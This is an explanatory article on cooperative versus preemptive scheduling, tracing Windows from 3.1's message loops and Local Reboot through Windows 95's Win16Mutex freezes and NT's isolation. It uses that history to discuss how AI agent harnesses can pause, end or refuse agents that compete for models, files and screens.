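# Cooperative and preemptive scheduling as a model for AI agents that share resources

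## What it means to yield a resource and to be interrupted

Cooperative and preemptive scheduling are two ways for several programs to share one computer. Under cooperative scheduling, a program keeps the processor until it gives it up. Under preemptive scheduling, the operating system can take the processor from a program that hasn't given it up and return it later. Microsoft Windows moved from cooperative to preemptive scheduling between the 1980s and the 1990s, after years in which one stuck program could freeze the whole desktop. Developers of AI agents now face a similar choice, because agents run side by side and compete for the same models, machines, files and screens.

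### Sharing one processor

A single processor runs one program at a time. It seems to play music, fetch mail and print all at once because it runs each program for a few thousandths of a second before switching to the next. Here, a *task* is one running program, or one run of an AI agent, that competes for a resource.

The operating system is itself a program, so while a task occupies the only processor, the operating system is not running and cannot switch to another task. *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), describes two ways for the operating system to get the processor back.

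In cooperative scheduling, the operating system waits for the running task to give up control. Most tasks do so often, since they need the operating system to open a file or send a message to another machine. Cooperative systems usually also offer an explicit *yield* call, which does nothing except give up the processor so that another task can run. To yield a resource is to give it up voluntarily. Cooperative scheduling fails when a task neither yields nor requests anything, for instance because a programming error puts it in an endless loop. The only remedy then is to restart the machine. Reineke names Windows 3.x and several versions of Mac OS among the systems that worked this way in the university lecture *Limited Direct Execution*.

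Preemptive scheduling needs hardware support. A *timer interrupt* is a signal from a clock device, typically sent every few milliseconds, that halts the running task, whether or not it has finished, and runs a preset part of the operating system. The operating system starts the timer when the machine boots, and the processor prevents ordinary programs from changing it. According to course notes from Harvard University, this is because a program with access to the timer could switch it off or set it to go off once a year.

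After the interrupt, the operating system either lets the same task continue or makes a *context switch*. It saves the contents of the processor's registers, which include the place the task had reached, and loads the contents it saved earlier for another task. The halted task later resumes where it left off. The Arpaci-Dusseaus cite a measurement of roughly 6 microseconds per switch on a 1996 machine, and less than 1 microsecond on modern ones. The *time slice*, the longest a task may run before the system may switch to another, has to be much longer than the switch itself. A 6-microsecond switch wastes less than a thousandth of the processor's time if the slice is 10 milliseconds, but half of it if the slice is 6 microseconds. If the slice is too long, however, the user notices a delay after each keystroke.

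### Locks and safe points

Preemption creates a problem that cooperative scheduling largely avoids. Suppose a program moves $100 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If the program yields only after both steps, no other task on that processor can run while the money is missing. Under preemption, a timer interrupt can stop the program between the two steps. Programmers therefore protect such code with a *lock*, which only one task can hold at a time. A task takes the lock, makes both changes and releases it. Any other task that needs the accounts has to wait for the lock, even if it gets turns on the processor in the meantime.

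Locks and other exclusive resources can produce a *deadlock*, a state in which each task waits for something another holds, so that none can proceed. *Deadlocks*, a chapter of Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Modern Operating Systems*, gives the example of two programs that each have to record a scanned document on a CD. One takes the scanner and then requests the CD recorder. The other has already taken the recorder and requests the scanner. Neither will ever run again. Tanenbaum cites a 1971 result by Coffman and colleagues that a deadlock requires four conditions at once:

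- Only one task at a time can use each resource.
- A task can hold one resource while it requests another.
- The system cannot forcibly take a resource from the task that holds it.
- The tasks wait for one another in a circle.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. For example, if all programs must request the scanner before the recorder, they cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle. The system can also break the circle by taking either device away from the program holding it, where that is possible.

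In *starvation*, by contrast, a task waits indefinitely while the system serves others. Tanenbaum's chapter describes a printer that always prints the shortest waiting file next. This policy seems fair and pleases most users, but a very long file never prints if short ones keep arriving. Printing files in the order they arrive solves the problem.

Whether a pause harms a task may also depend on where in the task's work it comes. A *safe point* is a place where the system can pause a task without leaving anything half done. For the bank program, that means before the subtraction or after the addition. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* explains how the Java programming language came to depend on such points. Java once had commands that let one thread (a strand of work inside a program, sharing memory with the others) stop or suspend another at almost any moment. Stopping a thread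 released its locks, so other threads could use data it had left half changed, and the damage might appear only hours or days later. Suspending a thread left its locks in place. If the thread that was supposed to resume it needed one of those locks first, the result was a deadlock.

Java removed both abilities. The recommended replacement is a flag that the target thread checks regularly, so that it stops or pauses in an orderly fashion. This is safer, but it is also a return to cooperation, since a thread that never checks the flag never stops. OpenJDK concedes that no general technique exists for a waiting thread that does not respond to an interrupt request, and adds that the old forced stop would not have worked on such a thread either. (A task that loses the processor to a timer interrupt keeps its locks too. That is usually tolerable because its next turn comes soon, whereas a suspension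 can last indefinitely.)

### Pausing, ending and refusing

"Interrupting" a task can mean pausing it, ending it or refusing its next request. These have quite different costs.

Pausing a task means the system takes a resource away from it and lets it resume later. Strictly speaking, only pausing is preemption. If the system saves and restores everything the task needs, the task loses only time.

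Ending a task is final, and how much harm it does depends on what the task had already done. In Tanenbaum's chapter, a compiler, which translates source text into a form the machine can run, can always start again from the beginning because a half-finished run doesn't affect the next one. The chapter's other example is a program that adds 1 to a database record. If an operator kills it after the addition and runs it again, the record goes up by 2 instead of 1. Periodic checkpoints, which are saved copies of a task's state, reduce the loss because the task can restart from the latest suitable copy, but they do not by themselves undo changes the task made outside that state.

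A task whose request is refused stays alive and keeps the resources it already holds. In some operating systems it then sleeps until the resource it requested is free; in others it receives an error and has to try again. Refusal can come before any damage is done, but it recovers nothing, so a program that is refused the CD recorder still holds the scanner. The banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1965, is a well-known method for deciding which requests to refuse. It postpones any request that would leave the system unable to guarantee that every task can finish. Tanenbaum's chapter describes it as wonderful in theory but "essentially useless" in practice, because the most a program will need is rarely known in advance. An AI agent's needs are presumably even harder to predict at the start of an open-ended assignment.

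### What a system can take back

Whether pausing is possible depends on the resource. Processor time is easy to take away, and memory is nearly as easy because the system can copy its contents to disk and back. Tanenbaum's chapter imagines a machine with room in memory for only one of two programs. The program on disk holds the printer, which the program in memory needs. The system can avoid a deadlock by swapping the two programs so that the one holding the printer can finish printing. Singh's Princeton lecture, *Deadlock*, lists the processor and memory as resources that a system can take away without harm, and files, locks and CD recorders as ones that it cannot simply take. Switching a CD recorder to another program in the middle of a disc ruins the disc.

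Whether a resource can be taken away without harm can depend on the moment. Taking a printer away halfway through a page spoils the page. Between pages, an operator can suspend the job, set the finished sheets aside, lend the printer to someone else and put the sheets back afterwards.

Some actions cannot be undone once they are complete. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, discuss how to restart failed programs from saved states. They point out that a printer cannot undo the printing of a character and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed. A sent email is also more an effect than a resource, and stopping the program that sent it does not bring it back. The survey requires a system to make sure, before it releases any output, that it can recover the state that produced that output. Otherwise a restarted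 program might behave as if it had not dispensed the money.

These differences largely determine the right design. A system can take back processor time whenever it needs to, without the task's cooperation. Forcing a task to stop when a page is half-printed or a file is half-changed does damage, so the system has to wait for a safe point or deny access at the outset. Interrupting an email is useful only before it is sent. A system can sometimes avoid the problem by never giving tasks the resource. For example, an operating system can reserve the printer for one small program and have all the others hand it their finished files. Tanenbaum's chapter recommends this where it works, but notes that not every device allows it.

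### AI agents and what they share

An AI *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and can start, pause or stop the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model produces either a final answer for the user or a *tool call*, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

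This structure gives the harness an advantage over a cooperative operating system. A program in an endless loop may never call the operating system again, but a model can act on files or websites only through the harness, which can pause the agent, end it or refuse the action at every tool call. However, the gap between two tool calls is not always a safe time to interrupt, since an agent may have changed only one of two files that have to match. A single tool call can also run for a long time. Bolin shows that the model can supply a time limit with each command it sends to Codex's shell tool. The harness should have final control over that limit, for the same reason that operating systems don't let ordinary programs control the timer.

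Saving an agent's state is also feasible. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs everything that happens in a session and stores the log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. This is roughly half of a context switch, and schedulers for agents build on similar ideas. The log preserves the agent's history but doesn't prevent changes elsewhere, so a file that the agent read before a pause may have changed by the time it resumes.

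Agents use models that serve many customers, and providers set rate limits on how much each account can send in a given period. Agents on the same account share its limit, so one busy agent can use up the others' allowance, and providers normally refuse requests beyond it. Agents also share machines. Anthropic's *Agent view* suggests running a bug fix, a code review and an investigation of an unreliable test at the same time, as separate sessions on the user's computer. If such sessions work in the same folder, one can overwrite another's edits. They may also depend on the same tools, such as a test database or a logged-in browser.

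The screen is the most literal case, because a desktop ordinarily has one pointer and one keyboard. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the documentation for screen control in the command-line version of its coding agent Claude Code, describes a lock. A session takes the lock at its first action on the screen and holds it until the session exits, even if the task finishes earlier. A second session that tries to use the screen gets an error. The user can press Escape to abort the current action at once, but this does not release the lock. A session left open after its work is done can therefore keep other agents from using the screen.

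OpenAI relies partly on the user to prevent conflicts. Its *Use your computer with Codex* advises against running two screen-control tasks in the same app at once, because Codex then has difficulty keeping track of the window. Agents can also avoid conflicts by sharing less. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* reports that several Codex agents can work at once with their own cursors, without disturbing the user, and Anthropic's *Computer use* describes giving an agent a separate virtual display. Agents may still have to share with people. The Mac app for Claude can now work in the background, and Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reports that when Claude does need the keyboard, it yields to the user by waiting until they have stopped typing.

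The history of operating systems only partly shows which of these resources agents can be trusted to yield, and which require something outside the agent that can interrupt it. A Windows program caught in a loop could not respond to a message that others were waiting. An agent can read such a message and act on it, but whether it does so reliably needs to be tested.

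## 1985 to 1994: Windows programs had to give up the processor themselves

From Windows 1.0 in 1985 to Windows 3.1 in the early 1990s, Microsoft scheduled Windows programs cooperatively. A program gave up the processor at the point in its code where it checked for messages. Apple's classic Mac OS also scheduled programs cooperatively, and they had to call a function such as WaitNextEvent every so often, according to Apple's *The Cooperative Multitasking Environment*.

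### The message loop

A Windows program mostly responds to messages. A message is a short record of an event, such as a mouse click or a keystroke, with the window it concerns, the time and the position of the mouse. Petzold (1990), in *Programming Windows*, gives the loop at the centre of a typical program:

```
while (GetMessage(&msg, NULL, 0, 0))
{
    TranslateMessage(&msg);
    DispatchMessage(&msg);
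}
```

The first line fetches the next message and copies it into `msg`. The `NULL` and the zeros mean the program accepts any message for any of its windows. If there is no message, the call doesn't return until one arrives. The loop ends when the message is an instruction to quit. `TranslateMessage` processes keystrokes. `DispatchMessage` passes the message to the *window procedure*, the part of the program that does what the message requires, such as redrawing the window or opening a file. `DispatchMessage` returns only when the window procedure has finished.

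Nearly all the program's work therefore happens inside `DispatchMessage`, and other Windows programs normally run while it is inside `GetMessage`. Hardware interrupts still occur between calls to `GetMessage`, so the mouse pointer keeps moving, but the same program resumes after each interrupt.

A call to `GetMessage` is only an offer to yield. Gunderson (1992), in *GetMessage and PeekMessage Internals*, lists what Windows 3.1 did during the call, which in outline was this:

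1. It looked in the program's own queue for messages that programs had posted there, and returned the first one.
2. It looked at the system queue, a single list of keyboard and mouse events for all programs. If the event at the front was for this program, it returned that event as a message.
3. It checked whether any of the program's windows needed repainting, and if so returned a paint message.
4. If it had found nothing so far, it yielded, and other programs ran.
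5. When control came back, it checked whether any timer the program had set had run out, and if so returned a timer message.
6. If there was still nothing, it put the program to sleep until an event woke it.

At each yield, Windows went round a circular list of programs and ran the next one that was not asleep.

The order of the steps sets the priorities. Paint messages come late because handling other messages often changes what the window should show. Pietrek, in *Inside the Windows Messaging System*, gives this reason, and Gunderson adds that Windows merged all the areas in need of repainting, so one paint message could replace several. Timers come after the yield because a program with a fast timer would otherwise always have a message waiting and would never let go of the processor. (The sources differ slightly on painting. Petzold writes that Windows could also switch away from a program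 that had only paint messages waiting, whereas Gunderson's list puts the yield after the paint check.)

### Long work in small pieces

The loop works well as long as each message takes little time to handle. For longer jobs, Microsoft's *Introduction to Nonpreemptive Multitasking in Windows* told programmers to divide the work into small pieces and offer to yield after each one. The usual tool was `PeekMessage`, which checks for messages as `GetMessage` does, but returns even if it finds none. In simplified form:

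```
while (work_left)
{
    if (PeekMessage(&msg, NULL, 0, 0, PM_REMOVE))
    {
        TranslateMessage(&msg);
        DispatchMessage(&msg);
    }
    else
        do_next_piece();
}
```

If a message is waiting, the program handles it. If not, `PeekMessage` lets other programs run and then returns without one, and the program does one more piece of its own work. `PM_REMOVE` takes each message out of the queue. Without it, the same message would still be there at the next check and the program would never yield.

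Windows also had a function called `Yield`, which gave up the processor without checking for messages. Gunderson explains why this was no substitute for checking them. Windows hands out input strictly in order. If the user moves the mouse over the window of a program that is busy computing, and that movement is first in the system queue, it holds up all later input. When the busy program calls `Yield`, the next program wakes up, finds that the first event is not its own and goes back to sleep. The busy program then resumes, still blocking the input queue, which the other programs need as much as the processor.

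Strict ordering could also cause a deadlock. Microsoft's *When you share an input queue, you have to wait your turn* (2013) describes a program A that, while handling a click, sends a message to program B, which responds by opening a dialog box. A waits for B to reply, B waits for the user to answer the dialog box, and the input queue waits for A to finish handling the click. To avoid this, Windows made the queue stop waiting if a program asked for input while handling a message from another program.

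### How long everyone else waits

Suppose a spreadsheet takes 30 seconds to recalculate and does it all in response to one message. Two seconds into the recalculation, the user clicks on a word processor. Windows records the click in the system queue, but the word processor can't fetch it for another 28 seconds. The user can type ahead, but the queue holds only 120 events, and each keystroke takes up two, one for pressing the key and one for releasing it. At four keystrokes a second, the queue fills in 15 seconds, or sooner if the mouse moves. After that, the computer beeps and accepts no more input.

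Suppose the spreadsheet instead does the same work in 600 pieces of 50 milliseconds and offers to yield after each. If no other program is busy, a click on the word processor waits at most 50 milliseconds, and about 25 on average. The spreadsheet now has to check for messages 600 times. If each check and switch takes one millisecond, an assumption for this example, the recalculation takes 30.6 seconds plus whatever time the other programs use. Pieces of 5 milliseconds would need 6,000 checks and take 36 seconds, again plus the other programs' time.

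This involves the same trade-off as choosing a time slice, but each programmer had to make it separately and in advance. A loop that processes 500 cells between checks might go 50 milliseconds without checking on the programmer's machine and 200 on a customer's older one.

Microsoft also suggested doing one piece of work at each timer message. Unlike a `PeekMessage` loop, this method was limited by the Windows timer, which could go off only about every 55 milliseconds. At that rate, 600 pieces would take at least 33 seconds and 6,000 pieces about five and a half minutes.

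The word processor's worst wait depends on how long each of the other programs can run before it yields. An event for the word processor may arrive just as another program begins its longest run, so the worst wait is at least as long as the longest run of any other program. It is at most the sum of the other programs' longest runs, because each gets at most one turn before the word processor does. If three other programs yield every 50 milliseconds and a fourth runs for 30 seconds, the worst wait is between 30 and 30.15 seconds.

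The program that goes longest without yielding therefore determines how long the others wait. If the programmers of the other three halve their pieces to 25 milliseconds, the upper limit on the wait falls by only 75 milliseconds. Even a program that yields thousands of times an hour can freeze the desktop for a minute if it once runs that long without yielding.

### Why the design was reasonable

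In 1983, when Windows 1.0 was in development, a typical PC had a 4.7 MHz processor, 256 KB of memory and two floppy disk drives, according to Microsoft's *Why are the rules for GetWindowText so weird?* (2003). The history *Doing Windows, Part 3* (2018) notes that cooperative systems are easier to write than preemptive ones and use fewer resources.

Preemption was possible on PCs of that generation, however. IBM's TopView, which ran several MS-DOS programs side by side, had preemptive scheduling when it went on sale in March 1985, before Windows. But it displayed only text, and it needed 512 KB of memory to be useful, twice what the typical machine of 1983 had. It failed in the market, though apparently not because of its scheduler. *Doing Windows, Part 3* puts more weight on TopView's limited appeal beyond expert users and on the memory shortage that affected all such products.

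The early machines also had no hardware to manage memory. Windows sometimes moved blocks of memory to join up free space, so a program that had saved a block's address could later find something else there. Under cooperative scheduling, a block could move only during a call to Windows, and programmers could prepare for that. If Windows could have switched programs between any two instructions, a block might have moved at any time. This argument for cooperative scheduling was weaker by 1990. According to Microsoft's *Under the Hood Happy 10th Anniversary Windows*, Windows 3.0 could use newer processors to detect some stray memory accesses, such as a read beyond the end of a block.

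The design also protected Windows itself. For example, the heap manager, which kept track of free memory, needed no lock while it updated its records, because no other Windows program could run in the meantime. This code was no longer safe under preemption, so Windows 95 had to put a lock around much of it.

Programmers got the same benefit in their own code. Petzold notes that a new message does not interrupt a program still handling the last one. Pietrek writes that a message won't disrupt a program partway through a long series of numbers.

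Programmers had to be careful with some calls to Windows. Displaying a message box, for instance, also let other programs run. Pietrek warns that a program could cause a deadlock by displaying one while another program was waiting for its reply, and recommends replying first. Some calls also made Windows call the program's window procedure again before the first call had returned. These calls were visible in the program's source code, but nothing there shows where a timer interrupt will occur.

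### What programs came to assume

A program could run only when every other program had yielded, so no other program could be stuck, and it was always safe to send one a message and wait for the answer. Microsoft's article on GetWindowText shows how deeply Windows relied on this. The function returns the text of a window, such as its title. In early Windows it got the text by sending the window a message, with no time limit and no provision for a window that didn't answer. Once Windows could take the processor away from a stuck program, other programs could keep running and send it messages, and a call like this could wait forever, so Microsoft had to change the rules for the function.

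Windows 3.1 also did not release all the resources a program had used when the program ended. Some programs relied on this and deliberately left resources behind for other programs to use, according to Microsoft's reviewer's guide to Windows 95.

Many programs also kept checking for messages when they had nothing to do, by calling `PeekMessage` in an endless loop. According to *Asynchronous Input and the Window Manager*, a set of programming notes for Windows NT, `PeekMessage` was the most frequently called function in 16-bit Windows, the family that includes Windows 3.1. Other programs could still run during these loops, but Gunderson points out that the computer never appeared idle, so Windows could not use idle time to write cached data to disk or save battery power. He advises that programs with no work left call `WaitMessage`, which puts them to sleep.

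### Advice to programmers and Local Reboot

Microsoft's main remedy was to ask programmers to cooperate. Its introduction to multitasking calls a program that doesn't regularly check for messages "very impolite". Pietrek uses similar language about a database program that locks out all other Windows programs for 45 minutes while it sorts 300,000 records. *Yielding Control to Background Applications* tells developers of 16-bit programs to yield at all times so that accessibility aids can run, because some users can't operate the computer without them.

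Advice could help a programmer who hadn't thought about long jobs, but not with a bug that put a program in an endless loop. Even finding such bugs was awkward, because a debugger stops the program at a chosen point, and a stopped program can't call `GetMessage`. A debugger that was itself an ordinary Windows program then couldn't receive the mouse click telling it to continue. Pietrek gives this as the reason two leading debuggers for Windows, from Borland and Microsoft, ran in text mode.

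Windows 3.1 added a feature called Local Reboot, which let the user press Ctrl+Alt+Del to end a single program without restarting the computer. Raymond (2014), in *Who wrote the text for the Ctrl+Alt+Del dialog in Windows 3.1?*, points out that cooperative scheduling made the program at fault easy to identify, since it was the one that hadn't given the processor back.

Microsoft's *What did Windows 3.1 do when you hit Ctrl+Alt+Del?* (2014) explains how the system checked whether programs were still yielding the processor. The scheduler set a byte in memory to 1 every time it regained control. When the user pressed Ctrl+Alt+Del, a driver set the byte to 0 and waited three quarters of a second. If the byte was 1 again, programs were still yielding, and Windows reported that none had stopped responding. If it was still 0, and no device driver was responsible, a Windows program was holding on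 to the processor.

Even then, Windows tried to bring the program to a safe point before ending it. It allowed up to 3¼ seconds for unfinished interrupt work. Then, if the program was in the middle of a call to the Windows kernel, Windows ran the processor one instruction at a time until the program had left the kernel. It stopped waiting after 5,000 instructions, unless the program was in the heap manager, which had no limit. Only then could the user press Enter to close the program and lose any unsaved work in it, Escape to go back and wait, or Ctrl+Alt+Del again to restart the computer.

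The test could not distinguish a stuck program from a busy one. The spreadsheet that recalculates for 30 seconds without yielding would fail it, although it would have finished if left alone. A program stuck in a loop would pass if it still checked for messages. Microsoft's account suggests that this second case was common. It also mentions a setting for developers that skipped the test and ended whichever program had the processor when the user pressed the keys.

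Local Reboot was also unreliable. Microsoft admitted in its reviewer's guide that the feature often failed to end a Windows program or brought down the entire system. The guide promoted Windows 95, so Microsoft had a reason to be hard on the older version, but its support articles from the period describe similar failures. *During Long Q+E Query, CTRL+ALT+DEL Not Functioning Properly* describes a user trying to close a database program during a long query. Windows displays a message that it can't close the program, and pressing the keys again doesn't restart the computer either. *CTRL+ALT+DEL Requires Reboot in Windows Version 3.1* advises users of Microsoft's CodeView debugger to choose a full restart, because the other two options could leave Windows unstable.

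The feature also depended on which mode Windows was running in. According to Microsoft's *Always On Top Applications May Hang Windows 3.1 Tutorial*, the tutorial supplied with Windows 3.1 could lock up the computer. Users in 386 enhanced mode, which required a newer processor, could end it with Ctrl+Alt+Del, sometimes only after several attempts, but users in standard mode had to restart the machine.

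## From 1993: Windows takes the processor back, and a shared lock can still freeze it

Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993, and Windows 95 used timer interrupts to take the processor away from programs that did not yield. Among Windows programs, both systems fully applied this only to those written for Win32, the new 32-bit programming interface. Older 16-bit programs, the kind that ran on Windows 3.1, normally still yielded voluntarily to one another. On Windows 95 they also shared a lock with the 32-bit programs, so one stuck 16-bit program could still freeze the desktop.

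### What had to change first

A timer interrupt can stop a program between any two instructions, so the next program may find shared data half changed. According to Microsoft's *How 16-Bit and 32-Bit Programs Multitask in Windows 95*, the 32-bit system functions avoided this by either keeping separate data for each thread or locking the data that threads shared. This made the functions *reentrant*, meaning that a second program can safely call one while the first is partway through it.

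Each 32-bit program also got its own address space, so the same address referred to different memory in different programs and one program could not easily overwrite another's data. The 16-bit programs had all shared one address space, and some relied on this to pass drawing tools such as pens and brushes to each other, or to write directly into another program's data.

The separation was incomplete on Windows 95. The upper half of every program's address range held most of the operating system, and a 32-bit program could write to almost all of it, including the disk cache (Kennedy, 1995, *The Elegant Kludge*). Windows NT kept programs from accessing these parts.

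The third change was to input. In 16-bit Windows, a program that had not finished handling a click held up the input of all the others. Preemption alone would not have solved this, since a stuck program could lose the processor every few milliseconds and still block the shared input queue. Win32 therefore gave each thread its own queue, so that a thread that stopped reading its input blocked only itself. Microsoft's *Asynchronous input vs synchronous input, a quick introduction* (2013) describes a dedicated system thread that takes events from the hardware and distributes them to these queues.

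Threads are an exception if Windows attaches them to one another, for instance because one thread's window is the parent of another's. Attached threads share a queue, and Microsoft explains that they take turns with one another under the old 16-bit rules.

### The arithmetic of time slices

Windows NT gives the processor to the ready thread with the highest priority. Threads of equal priority take turns (*round robin*). Microsoft's *Priority Inversion and Windows NT Scheduler* lists the time slice in NT 3.1 and 3.5 as two clock ticks, or 15 milliseconds on ordinary PCs. *Windows95 Scheduling Policies* lists it as about 20 milliseconds in Windows 95.

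Suppose *n* threads of equal priority are ready to run and each uses its full slice, *q*. Each context switch takes a time *c*. When a thread's slice ends, the other *n* − 1 threads each run once before it gets another turn, so it waits about

(*n* − 1)(*q* + *c*)

not counting the final switch back to it. Every slice of useful work costs one switch, so the share of processor time lost is

*c* / (*q* + *c*).

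The table works this out for six threads, assuming that each switch takes 0.1 milliseconds. That is much longer than the 6 microseconds measured on a 1996 machine, but saving and restoring registers is only part of the overhead. In *Scheduling* (2020), the Arpaci-Dusseaus note that a switch also displaces data the processor had cached for the previous program.

| Time slice | Wait for the next turn | Processor time lost |
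|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 1 ms | 50% |
| 1 ms | 5.5 ms | 9.1% |
| 20 ms | 100.5 ms | 0.5% |
| 120 ms | 600.5 ms | 0.08% |
| 1 second | 5 seconds | 0.01% |

Lengthening the slice from 0.1 to 20 milliseconds recovers almost half of the processor's time. Lengthening it further to 120 milliseconds recovers less than half a percent more and adds half a second to the wait, which a user would notice.

Under cooperative scheduling, the spreadsheet made every other program wait 30 seconds. With 20-millisecond slices, it adds only about 20 milliseconds to each round, no matter how its programmer wrote it.

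A long job waits again before each of its slices. *Real Time Systems Design And Analysis* gives an example in which six jobs each need 600 milliseconds, a slice lasts 40 milliseconds, and a switch takes 2. Each job therefore needs 15 slices. In every round, a job waits for five other slices and six switches, which take 212 milliseconds in total. The last job finishes after at most 15 × 212 + 600 = 3,780 milliseconds, compared with 3,600 if switching took no time.

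Taking turns can also make jobs finish later on average, even when switching between them takes no time. In an example from *Scheduling*, three jobs of 5 seconds each arrive together. If they run one after another, they start after 5 seconds on average and finish after 10. If they take turns in 1-second slices, they start after 1 second on average but finish after 14.

Which of these matters more depends on what the computer is for, and Microsoft chose different time slices for different editions of Windows NT 4. According to the figures in *Win2K Quantums* (Russinovich, 1997), a background program on the Workstation edition got 20 milliseconds on a typical single-processor PC, and the foreground program could get up to 60. The Server edition gave every program 120 milliseconds, which suits a few programs that compute for long periods.

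The formula for the wait applies only among threads of equal priority. When a thread finished waiting, Windows NT temporarily raised its priority, by one point if it had waited for the disk and by five if it had waited for the keyboard. A word processor that had been waiting for a keystroke could therefore usually run almost at once, without waiting a full round. The thread then lost one point of the extra priority with each time slice it used up.

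### The lock that Windows 95 kept for 16-bit programs

Windows 95 had to run existing programs unchanged on PCs with only 4 MB of memory. Microsoft's reviewer's guide estimates that giving each 16-bit program its own copy of the old environment would have taken up to 2 MB per program. Microsoft instead kept the 16-bit programs together in one address space, where they still yielded to each other voluntarily.

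It also kept much of the old 16-bit code for managing windows and some of the code for drawing, and 32-bit programs used both. When a 32-bit program called a function in this code, the call went through a *thunk*, a piece of code that converts between the 32-bit and 16-bit formats.

The old 16-bit code was not reentrant. As *16- to 32-Bit Thunks and Preemption* explains, programmers often wrote it assuming that no other process would interrupt it until it yielded. Windows 95 preserved this assumption with a single system-wide lock, the Win16Mutex, which allowed only one thread at a time to use the 16-bit code.

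Microsoft's *Understanding Win16Mutex* sets out when programs held the lock:

- A 16-bit program held it the whole time it was running, from the moment it received a message until it next yielded.
- A 32-bit thread took it only when it called a function that used 16-bit code, and released it as soon as the call returned.

A 32-bit thread might therefore hold the lock just long enough to draw a line, while a 16-bit spreadsheet that recalculated for 30 seconds held it the whole time, even if it drew nothing. The timer could still interrupt the spreadsheet and let a 32-bit program run, but the interrupt did not release the lock.

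Most functions for windows and drawing needed the lock. According to Microsoft's article, Windows kernel functions, which handle files and memory, needed it only when a 32-bit program started a 16-bit one. Kennedy describes a kernel that relied more on 16-bit code, also using it to keep track of the current drive and folder. In both accounts, a 32-bit program without the lock could compute for a long time but do little on the screen.

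### How one program froze the others

Suppose a user is running a 16-bit spreadsheet alongside a word processor and a mail program, both 32-bit.

1. The spreadsheet receives a message and with it the Win16Mutex.
2. While handling the message, it enters an endless loop because of a programming error. It will never yield again.
3. Its time slice ends, and Windows 95 gives the processor to the word processor. The spreadsheet still holds the lock.
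4. The word processor works out where to break a line of text, which doesn't require the lock. It then calls a function to draw the line. The function needs the lock, so Windows puts the thread to sleep.
5. The mail program gets a turn, tries to update its list of messages and goes to sleep in the same way.
6. The spreadsheet gets the processor back and continues its loop. It now gets more of the processor's time than before, because the other programs are asleep.
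7. The user moves the mouse and presses keys, but nothing on the screen responds.

If the spreadsheet had only been busy, the other programs would have resumed when it finished. But it was in an endless loop, so it kept the lock until the user ended it or restarted the computer.

The separate input queues did not help either. Microsoft's *Windows 95's ticking death* explains that Windows had to know which window was under the pointer to send a mouse movement to the right program. For compatibility, while 16-bit code was running, Windows did not rearrange or remove windows and held new input in a buffer. When a 16-bit program hung, the buffer filled up, and then each keystroke or mouse movement produced only a tick from the speaker.

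This contradicts Microsoft's reviewer's guide, which said that a 32-bit program would keep running and receiving messages if a 16-bit one hung. The 32-bit program would keep running only until it needed the lock, and it received no new keystrokes or clicks. Microsoft's support article on multitasking acknowledges that a hung 16-bit program could hang a 32-bit one. The company's remedy was still Local Reboot, which did not always work. Kennedy considers Windows 95 good at closing hung programs, although he also writes that existing Windows programs most often failed by not processing messages.

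A 32-bit program could cause the same freeze deliberately. O'Reilly's *Unauthorized Windows 95 Update*, published in 1996, offered a small demonstration program that took the lock through an undocumented function and stopped the entire system. Microsoft's article on the lock states that programs had no access to it.

### Advice to keep work away from the lock

Microsoft recommended that a 32-bit program use one main thread for everything on the screen and other threads for work such as reading or writing a file. The other threads were not to call window or drawing functions. They could then continue if the main thread had to wait for a 16-bit program to yield.

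For example, a mail program with a single thread might download messages and update a progress bar after each one. If a 16-bit program holds the lock for 30 seconds, the download stops at the next update. If the mail program downloads in a second thread, only the progress bar stops, and the messages are on the disk when the screen responds again. But until then the second thread can't display anything, even an error message, and the user still can't click a button to cancel.

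This advice depended on programmers following it, as Microsoft's earlier advice about yielding had. But a 32-bit program that did all its work on one thread mostly held up itself, whereas a 16-bit program that didn't yield held up all the others.

### How Windows NT confined the old programs

Windows NT also ran 16-bit programs together by default, but inside a single 32-bit process. *Windows 16-bit Environment* explains that the system could interrupt this process like any other. When the process got its next turn, Windows always resumed the 16-bit program that had been running, so each 16-bit program still had to wait for another to yield before it could run.

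The 16-bit programs shared one input queue, separate from those of the 32-bit programs. According to *Input Queue*, a 16-bit program that blocked this queue could lock up the whole 16-bit group, but it did not affect any 32-bit program. NT also had no equivalent of the Win16Mutex for 32-bit programs to wait on, because its window and drawing code was reentrant.

From version 3.5, NT let users run an old 16-bit program in its own memory space, so that it could not hold up other 16-bit programs. Microsoft had left this option out of the first version partly because some programs needed to share memory. Microsoft's *Why 16-Bit Windows Applications Run in Single VDM* names Microsoft Mail and Schedule+, which used common code and data and could seriously malfunction if separated. It was hard to tell in advance which other programs would break.

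Platinum Technology's *Make Stability the Default for Win16 Apps Under NT 4.0* (1998) shows that the trade-off persisted. It explains how to isolate every 16-bit program automatically, but warns that doing so uses more memory and prevents users from linking or embedding part of one program's document in another's. Two isolated programs could also both freeze if they needed the same shared library file.

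NT's protection of its own window and drawing code also added delay. Until version 4.0, this code ran in a separate process, and calling it meant switching to that process and back. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 Workstation Architecture* reports that a drawing call took at least 70 microseconds on a 90 MHz Pentium. Version 4.0 moved the code into the core of the operating system, which cut the time to 4 or 5 microseconds. The code remained preemptible, but a fault in it could now crash the whole system.

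### Interrupting a task that holds a lock

Preemption takes back the processor, but not the other things a task holds. Shorter time slices would not have prevented the freeze on Windows 95, because the spreadsheet would still have held the lock after every interrupt.

In most cases the system can let the task run again until it releases the lock. This can go wrong if threads have different priorities. Suppose a low-priority thread holds a lock that a high-priority thread needs, while a medium-priority thread is busy with a long computation. The medium-priority thread gets all the processor time, so the low-priority thread can't release the lock, and the high-priority thread has to wait for both. This is called *priority inversion*.

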